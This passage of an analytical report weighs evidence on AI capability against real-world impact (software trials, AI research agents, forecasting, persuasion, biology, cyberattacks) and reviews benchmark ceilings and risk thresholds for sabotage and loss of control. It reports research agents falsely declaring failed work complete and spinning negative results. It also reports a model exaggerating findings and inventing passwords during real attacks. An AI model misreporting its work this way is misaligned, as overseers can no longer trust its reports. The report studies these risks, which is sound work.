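- **People with AI.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control as their tools improve. Their critics expect human supervision to become too slow or too easy to deceive.
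- **Authority and ownership.** AI might remain under owners who can replace it and take its earnings, or people might give it control that they cannot easily take back.
- **Outside limits.** If AI can influence officials or avoid institutions altogether, regulation and slow adoption will restrain it less than Kapoor and colleagues expect.
- **Room above human skill.** Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests, while the AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level.

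## Evidence from fields where skill and outcomes were both measured

In a few fields, researchers have measured both how well AI does on tests and how much it achieves when people use it for work. Comparing the two gives the most direct evidence on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest of a job, which is one of the main points the two sides dispute.

### Software development

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, could complete about half of the METR software tasks that take people an hour. Between February and June of that year, METR ran a randomised trial to see how much AI tools helped experienced programmers. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, most an hour or two long, from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to save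 them 24% of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved them about 20%.

One likely reason is that, unlike the contractors behind METR's time horizons, these developers knew their projects well and had less to gain from help. Automatic tests also don't measure everything that makes code useful. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark.

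METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial, and they now took 18% less time with AI than without it (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The overall saving is 20%, but if the developer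 holds back those two tasks, the trial measures 5%.

The blogger TFD looked for larger effects in the data METR collected. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates an average speed-up of 6%, rising to 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. These effects are modest, but the analysis can't account for tasks that developers never submitted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models "cause material acceleration". This is probably right, but the confidence intervals alone don't support it, and the conclusion rests partly on interviews and on the likely direction of the bias.

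Self-reported gains are much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing developers down in METR's first trial. The survey covered different people, and value is not the same as speed, so both results could be true. But METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

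METR gave everyone the same task to avoid the problem of withheld tasks. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on one task with a clear score, and nobody worked without AI, but it is still good evidence that better models now save skilled people time on work of this kind. The 2025 trial gave no reason to expect this.

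### Progress at an AI company

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, its effects could grow quickly. To check whether this was happening, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

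*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports an estimate that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The lower figure may mean that Anthropic's older scores understated its earlier progress, or that rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

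In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

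If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who did not work on the study, reasons in three steps:

1. AI improves through more training compute and through better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
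2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate at which methods improve takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace requires still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is that researchers now work as if they were ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits this calculation, but the result is very sensitive to the starting figure for the speed of progress. If progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, methods need to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and the second step gives 3.2 times as much labour instead of nine. Another estimate uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in a July note for METR that,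 under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers get done. That gain is much smaller than the increase in code because code is only one part of research.

METR's study is the strongest evidence so far that task skill has had a large practical effect, because Anthropic got better models sooner. But the study measures this effect in benchmark scores, so it shows that skill at checkable work helps produce more of the same skill. METR says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain.

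### Research without a score to improve

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research on their own. They obtained the research questions behind two unpublished papers that other scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike the data it learned from. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The scientists behind the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

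*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong accept. Before the experiments, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Both reviewers also said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and they found a few minor results interesting.

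The agents failed at deciding what to do next. On the personas question, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and then presented the negative results as findings. They had evidence that their papers were poor, because their own AI reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing course, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

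Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the result does not seem to depend on one company's model.

Older results support the same conclusion. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research agents, describes tests where agents beat human experts at AI research tasks when time was short and lost to them when it was long. In another study, reviewers judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than those of human researchers, but rated the human projects higher once experts had carried the ideas out. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and the survey found no later repeats. The survey also covers 849 failed runs by ten models. In 641 of those runs, the model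 ended with a message saying that the work was complete, so a manager who relied on such messages would greatly overestimate what the agents had done.

One round of tests on two papers can't show whether the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing, as Kapoor and colleagues believe it is. They plan to repeat the tests with better models, which should settle the question.

### Forecasting

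In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. They were referring particularly to teams of people, and especially to teams with simple automated tools.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI models and people about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.04 on that question, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

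In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Models had already overtaken the general public and were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, although the institute's 95% interval ran from December 2025 to January 2028.

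An AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, in the summer of 2025. It did better than most of the people who entered but worse than the best of them.

These results support the prediction as of 2025, but the prediction has no end date, and models are catching up with superforecasters. Even if models matched superforecasters by the projected date, that would not refute the prediction, because matching them is not meaningfully outperforming them. The prediction would be wrong if a model clearly beat a team of trained forecasters who were also using AI. ForecastBench does not test that, and many of its questions are about economic and other data series rather than politics.

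### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing it. More than 1,200 Americans took an online quiz that paid them for correct answers. As they answered, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding.

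When the persuader argued for wrong answers, people's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points with the AI and by about 8 with a human. Following the advice cost them money, so they were acting against their own interests in a small way. This result is evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because the human persuaders had no training in persuasion. A fairer test would use experienced salespeople or, since the task was deception, convicted fraudsters. The participants also risked only a small bonus, on questions where they had little reason to distrust the advice. Persuading someone to hand over their savings or betray their employer would be much harder.

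The largest experiments measured opinions instead of actions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive versions made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

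These gains matter for risk because developers could apply the same training to models that are already better at other things. But the participants were paid to read the arguments, and changing someone's answer on a survey is much easier than changing what they do. The prediction about persuasion looks like the weaker of the two, since an AI from 2024 already outdid ordinary people at a similar task. However, the prediction as worded requires a comparison with trained persuaders, which nobody has run yet.

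### Laboratory biology

In 2025, AI models overtook human experts on written questions about laboratory work. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 difficult questions about practical problems in virology. Expert virologists correctly answered an average of 22% of the questions they were given in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

AI can give people without training much of this skill, as long as the task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to AI models with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they did better than experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

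A randomised trial in a real laboratory had a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone on tasks representing a longer laboratory project. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). The difference is not meaningful, and the numbers are too small to reveal even a fairly large benefit.

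The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. On the task with the largest difference, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The researchers combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6. A small benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial showed nothing close to the fourfold gain on computer tasks.

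This trial took place in the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It also tested novices, and someone who has good laboratory technique and lacks only knowledge might gain much more from the same model. That person is also closer to the small group of skilled people that a biological catastrophe would require. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with current models and more participants to find out whether the gap is closing.

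### Cyberattacks

Tests are closer to practice in cybersecurity, because an attack takes place entirely on computers. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level security problems. It also became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

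In November 2025, Anthropic described a state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about 30 real organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, but it had also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the attackers had to check its results.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of these breaches are thought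 to involve AI, but the regulator's figure does not count them separately.

The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but otherwise not new. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This suggests that a well-run organisation can stop most such attacks, but many of the victims were evidently not well run. The agency also learns only about attacks that someone detects, so its count may leave out the most skilful ones.

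Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents took less than 12 hours to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact details, but said the agents had not reached its models or source code. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

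The gap between tests and real attacks seems to be closing faster in cybersecurity than in biology. Many attackers rely on cheap models that anyone can download. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates how far these models trail the best ones. Defenders therefore have roughly half a year after a high test score before the same skill becomes widely available.

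### Why skill carried over in some fields and not others

Quick feedback explains much of the difference within AI research. It is easy to measure whether a program runs faster, and the agents that did all the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues could see at once when something had broken. But a lack of feedback during the work doesn't explain everything, because those agents received many critical reviews and responded badly to them. They probably lacked practice, because developers don't have many reliably judged research projects to train them on. If AI reviewers become good enough to supply those judgements, this gap could close quickly.

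In the two biology studies, novices with AI did far better on on-screen tasks but hardly better at the laboratory bench. The obvious explanation is physical handling, because novices at the bench had to notice that something looked wrong and describe it to the model before it could help. The studies also differed in their tasks and in how long people worked, so handling may not explain the whole difference. Cameras that show the model the work, or the laboratory robots that some companies already use, might improve results at the bench without the model needing to know more biology.

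Access matters most in persuasion and cybersecurity. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers gave each AI a listener who had agreed to pay attention, but a company or government would first have to reach people and keep them talking. In cybersecurity, attackers can reach any computer connected to the internet, so a skilled system already has much of what it needs.

An attacker's success also depends on the defenders, so the same skill can cause many breaches at poorly protected organisations and very few at others. Unlike a laboratory technique or a mathematics problem, defenders can improve in response. Cybersecurity is therefore the closest of these fields to the contests described in arguments about AI takeover, and the autumn attacks suggest that skill brings power most quickly over people who have not prepared for it.

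## Which measures keep headroom at high levels

A measure that tells today's AI systems apart may fail to do so for much stronger ones. It can run out of headroom in three ways:

- A model hits a test ceiling when it passes every item. FrontierMath and METR's task suite both came close to this in 2026.
- It hits a task ceiling when no better performance exists. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, and a cleverer player could not do better.
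- It hits a yardstick ceiling when no person can do the task or judge the result, so the scale has no reference. METR cannot time people on a task that nobody can finish.

Writing harder items removes a test ceiling, but it does nothing about a task ceiling.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level that seems achievable. They found saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, more often in older ones. Having experts write the questions reduced saturation, but keeping the questions private did not.

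Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, which they count as 100 so that very large tests do not distort the results. If the two models score 95% and 94%, the index is 0.91 out of 1. If they score 20% and 19%, it is 0.97, even though both models get about four-fifths of the questions wrong. A high index therefore shows that the top models' scores are close together, not that they are near the ceiling, and some of the 29 benchmarks may have plenty of room left. Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" when scores are close together well below the ceiling, and note that a new kind of model can end it.

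### The best possible forecast

In forecasting, anyone can calculate the task ceiling for an event whose true chance is known. Suppose the chance is 70% and a forecaster gives the probability f. The expected squared error is

0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f² = 0.21 + (f − 0.7)².

The last term is zero when f is 0.7, which leaves an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. No forecaster can expect a lower error. Someone who always answers 50% can expect 0.25, and someone who answers 60% can expect 0.22, so most of their error is the 0.21 that skill can't remove.

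Small gaps like these are also hard to detect. Telling the 60% forecaster from the perfect one would take about 340 independent questions of this kind, if the gap has to be twice its standard error. The Metaculus Cup has about 50 questions, so one tournament cannot show who is closest to the ceiling. AI systems do seem to be making progress in the Cup. One from the company Preseen came third this spring, behind two humans, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Mantic's system had come eighth the previous summer.

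The ceiling also depends on what a forecaster can find out. If half of the "70%" events really have a 95% chance and the other half 45%, a forecaster who can tell them apart expects an average error of about 0.15, below the supposed minimum of 0.21. People who disagree about how far AI can improve at forecasting largely disagree about how many such differences remain to be found.

### Ranking systems and calling one "twice as capable"

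A measure with headroom may still support only weak claims about how far apart two systems are. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies a standard classification of scales to AI. A leaderboard only ranks models. An item-response score also allows comparisons of differences, as degrees Celsius do, but has no true zero. Energy use and training time have a true zero, so we can say that one model used twice as much energy as another.

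The Epoch Capabilities Index is an item-response scale. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. A model at 160 is therefore ahead of GPT-5 by half as much as GPT-5 is ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but that doesn't mean it is 15% more capable, because the percentage depends on which two values Epoch chose. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, GPT-5's score would be 67% higher.

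*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that AI evaluators should aim for scales with a true zero, and grades tasks from 0 to 5 on how much of each ability they demand. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tie those levels to the world's population:

level = −log_B(share of people who would succeed).

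With a base B of 10, one person in 100 can do a level-2 task and one in 10,000 can do a level-4 task. "Twice the level" therefore has a definite meaning, though people who can do the level-4 task are 100 times as rare.

With 8 billion people and a base of 10, this scale has a yardstick ceiling just below level 10, where only one person in the world would succeed. Romero and colleagues also found that the base differs between abilities. It was about 5 for knowledge and 17 for attention, which would put their ceilings near levels 14 and 8. These bases are uncertain because language models estimated the world's success rates from school and reasoning tests taken by far smaller groups.

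Even ranking two systems may be impossible if each is better at some tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that any single score for general intelligence depends on arbitrary weights. A system might score 3.56 under one model of intelligence and get a very different score under another that is just as plausible. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in a combined score. The choice of weights matters less when one system is better at nearly everything, because most choices then give the same ranking.

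### How the measures compare

| Measure | Test ceiling | Task ceiling | Yardstick ceiling | What "twice as much" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Yes, near 100% | Yes, if perfect answers exist | Yes, if nobody can check the answers | Twice as many passes, which need not be twice the skill |
| Time horizons | Yes, when the long tasks run out | No, since tasks can always be longer | Yes, if no person can finish the task | Tasks that take people twice as long |
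| Composite indices | Yes, when models pass the hardest benchmark | Same as for the benchmarks | Same as for the benchmarks | Nothing, because the zero is arbitrary |
| GDP and revenue | No | Partly, if fixed inputs cap output | Partly, since buyers must judge the product | Twice the money, though long-run GDP depends on the prices used |
| Energy commanded | No | Only at astronomical levels | No | Twice the power in watts |
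| Universal intelligence | Only if evaluators use a sample of environments | Yes, since total reward has a maximum | No, since it needs no human reference | Little, since scores depend on the programming language |
| Optimization bits | No | Yes, at the system's favourite outcome | Yes, if nobody can tell what the system wants | Twice the bits, but a vastly rarer outcome |
| Strategic advantage | Yes, if the system wins every trial | Yes, when no rival can resist | Yes, when people always lose | Depends on how decisive the contest is |

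Energy commanded has the most headroom, because the Sun gives out about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. But today's models all score close to zero, so this measure cannot separate a weak model from a strong one until a system has begun to gain physical control, which may be too late.

It is easier to rank systems by strategic advantage than to measure how many times stronger one is than another. Suppose a system wins 80% of its contests with a rival, so its odds are 4 to 1. By the earlier contest formula, it is four times as strong if m, the decisiveness of the contest, is 1, but only about 1.4 times as strong if m is 4. An evaluator can't tell which is right from win rates against one rival alone, and would have to vary something measurable, such as money or computing power, and see how the odds changed.

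### Whether the world leaves room above human skill

A measure with no ceiling is of little use if performance on the tasks themselves cannot improve. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that AI will far surpass people at few real-world cognitive tasks. They treat chess as an exception. In many other areas, they think human performance is already close to a limit set by chance, and they base their predictions about forecasting and persuasion on this.

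Grace thinks there is probably a lot of headroom but gives several kinds of task that have little. In some, people already get nearly all the available value. Designers can hardly improve forks, for example. Others involve predicting chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about ten days.

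*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a more general reason for limits in open settings. When many variables interact, they have so many possible outcomes that no physical computer could evaluate them all. This rules out perfect planning for any system, but people face the same limit, so it does not imply that AI can't plan better than they do. Heylighen accepts that AI may come to make better decisions than humans.

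The AI Futures Project also rejects a ceiling at the human level. It argues that people in 1980 might have put the limit for forecasting at the level of professional pundits, whom superforecasters later surpassed. This example makes a ceiling at today's level of forecasting less likely, but it does not show how much room is left.

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, thinks forecasting has very little room for improvement. In 2010, he and several co-authors found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models for sports and 6% more accurate for film revenues. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a reply by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. Good sports forecasts beat a guess of 50% by about 0.04 in squared error, while professionals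 on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose questions are mostly geopolitical, beat it by 0.13. A limit found in sports therefore doesn't carry over to politics.

Alexander tries to estimate the limit of forecasting skill on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. AI would reach 56 if it improved on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, and 65 if the gain were as large as the best team's over ordinary professionals. A comparison with chess gives 85. Alexander admits that these are rough guesses, and three analogies are not enough to establish the limit.

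Alexander estimates that when a prediction market put an event at 50% and the event then happened, such an AI would on average have given it 54% to 62%. A well-calibrated forecaster could reach 54% by splitting the market's 50% questions into two equal groups, one where the true chance is 64% and one where it is 36%. The squared error would fall only from 0.25 to 0.23. Yet if the forecaster staked 28% of its money on the likelier side each time, at even odds, a typical run of 100 bets would multiply its money about fifty-fold.

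Small advantages stop compounding when there is nobody left to win from. A startup founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The founder said the AI could not repeat this because it had already taken the easy money and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest. Grace makes the same point about contests in general. An AI may have a lot of room to beat people in court, but if both sides hire AI lawyers, neither may end up better off.

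Measures of speed and volume can have headroom even where accuracy cannot improve. When Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether colds would become half as common by 2040, the answer took five minutes and cost $8. He estimates that a team of human superforecasters would need weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. An organisation could therefore use AI to forecast the results of thousands of possible decisions, an advantage that accuracy scores would not measure.

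Whether extra thinking keeps improving results is a separate dispute. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sets out two opposing cases. In the pessimistic case, results grow with the logarithm of effort, so going from a thousand researchers to a million adds only as much as going from one to a thousand. In the optimistic case, an AI uses each improvement to improve itself further. If each unit of improvement leads to k further units, one initial unit produces a total of 1/(1 − k) units when k is below 1, which is 2 units when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k stays at 1 or above, the total keeps growing until something else limits it.

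Yudkowsky argues for large returns partly on the grounds that later gains in intelligence during human evolution did not take ten times as long as earlier ones. He calls this version of the argument heavily oversimplified. The evolutionary record is evidence against a logarithmic ceiling just above our ancestors' intelligence, but it is weak evidence about a ceiling above ours.

The case for headroom is strongest in science and engineering. Despite his doubts about forecasting, Reeves expects AI to become far better than people at most other things. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares predicting that AI will not surpass people at forecasting to predicting that it will not beat them at Candy Land, a children's game that involves no skill. Such a prediction could be right and still show very little about AI's limits at other tasks.

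The room for improvement in a task also depends on how narrowly one defines it. Grace says that machines can't get much more energy out of a given amount of fuel than people already do. But if the task is to supply as much energy as possible, there is enormous room for improvement because a system could turn to other sources. An AI seeking power would not be limited to the narrow version of a task.

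### When headroom matters

A test that has saturated may already have served its purpose. Experts averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test. If advice as good as an expert virologist's is enough to make a model dangerous, the test could show that a model had reached that level with more than three-quarters of the scale still unused. It would not matter if later models all scored 100%, as long as somebody had acted on the earlier result.

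A saturated test doesn't help assess risk when the danger depends on how far AI is ahead of people. If a system and a team of experts both score 99%, the system may be slightly better or far better than the team. Harder questions would help only until nobody could write or mark them.

The best chess programs now beat the best humans so reliably that win rates barely change as the programs improve, but progress can still be measured by making the programs start with fewer pieces. According to Alexander, a handicap of one pawn was once enough to let the top humans win, and the figure has since risen to 2.4 pawns. Contests between AI agents and people would also keep their headroom if evaluators cut the agent's resources until it won only half the time.

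Even this measure would reach its ceiling if people lost no matter how large the handicap. That hardly matters for a warning about takeover, because by then people would long since have stopped being able to reliably beat the agent on equal terms.

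## How the choice of measure moves dangerous thresholds

To set a dangerous threshold, people have to choose a measure as well as a level. Companies and governments have based thresholds on how much a model helps attackers, how much it speeds up research, how much computation went into training it and how many people an incident could hurt. The same model can exceed one of these thresholds while remaining well below another.

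### Thresholds in company policies and law

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- Known weapons: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
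- Novel weapons: a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model to develop a weapon whose effects would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Without it, they would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.
- Sabotage: people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is good enough at working alone and at subterfuge that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
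- Automated research: either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI has plausibly caused much of a doubling in the rate of progress and further acceleration seems likely.

The weapons thresholds measure help given to attackers. The sabotage threshold combines skill with affordances, since a model would fall below the threshold if nobody relied on the model or gave it access. The research threshold uses task skill in one version and research speed-up in the other. This threshold is also meant to cover energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

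Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each normally tripled in a year, "effective" computing power would grow ninefold in that year. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold.

Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the safeguards it plans to adopt itself from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. However, it promises to delay development if it passes the research threshold with a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic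 risk is contained.

Other developers and governments use different mixtures of measures.

| Framework | Examples of what puts a model or developer over the line | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons; at the "critical" level, producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Help given to attackers; research speed-up |
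| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Helping attackers cause severe harm; substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings; speeding up AI progress well beyond historical rates | Help given to attackers; task skill; research speed-up |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, after which developers who sign the code define their own risk tiers, mainly by capability | Training compute, then the developer's choice |
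| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Training compute; revenue; size of harm |

Two frameworks can use the same measure but have very different thresholds. A company whose progress had doubled because of AI could meet Anthropic's research threshold and still be far below OpenAI's critical threshold, which requires progress five times as fast.

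Definitions of severe harm differ more. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sotala's definition of a catastrophic risk requires at least ten million deaths. A model could pose a catastrophic risk under California's law while being far from able to carry out the takeover that most of the arguments in the earlier sections are about.

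Training compute is the easiest of these measures to apply in advance, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a proxy for what a model can do. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match an older one trained with 10²⁶ after about two years. A fixed limit would then miss models as capable as those it once covered. The compute limits mainly determine which developers have to assess their models, and those developers still have to decide what level of capability is dangerous. Company frameworks have served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI, so the laws give little independent guidance on where that level lies.

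### Thresholds for loss of control

A threshold for loss of control is harder to write than one for weapons because people disagree about what the phrase means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no common one that policymakers could act on. Some definitions require AI to be more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a sufficiently capable machine. In the *International AI Safety Report*, loss of control means there is no clear path to regaining it, whereas under the European code it may be reversible.

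Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. These degrees classify outcomes, so an evaluator cannot use them to decide what test score should cause alarm. Because researchers understand little about which capabilities contribute to loss of control, Stix and colleagues set no capability thresholds and do not try to describe how capabilities combine.

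Separate thresholds for each capability can badly misjudge the risk from capabilities in combination. Suppose a harmful plan requires hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and evaluators raise an alarm if a model's success rate in any of them reaches 80%. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds 70% of the time in each completes the plan 34% of the time but raises no alarm. A model that succeeds 95% of the time in hacking but only 20% of the time in persuasion and in planning raises an alarm, yet it completes the plan less than 4% of the time.

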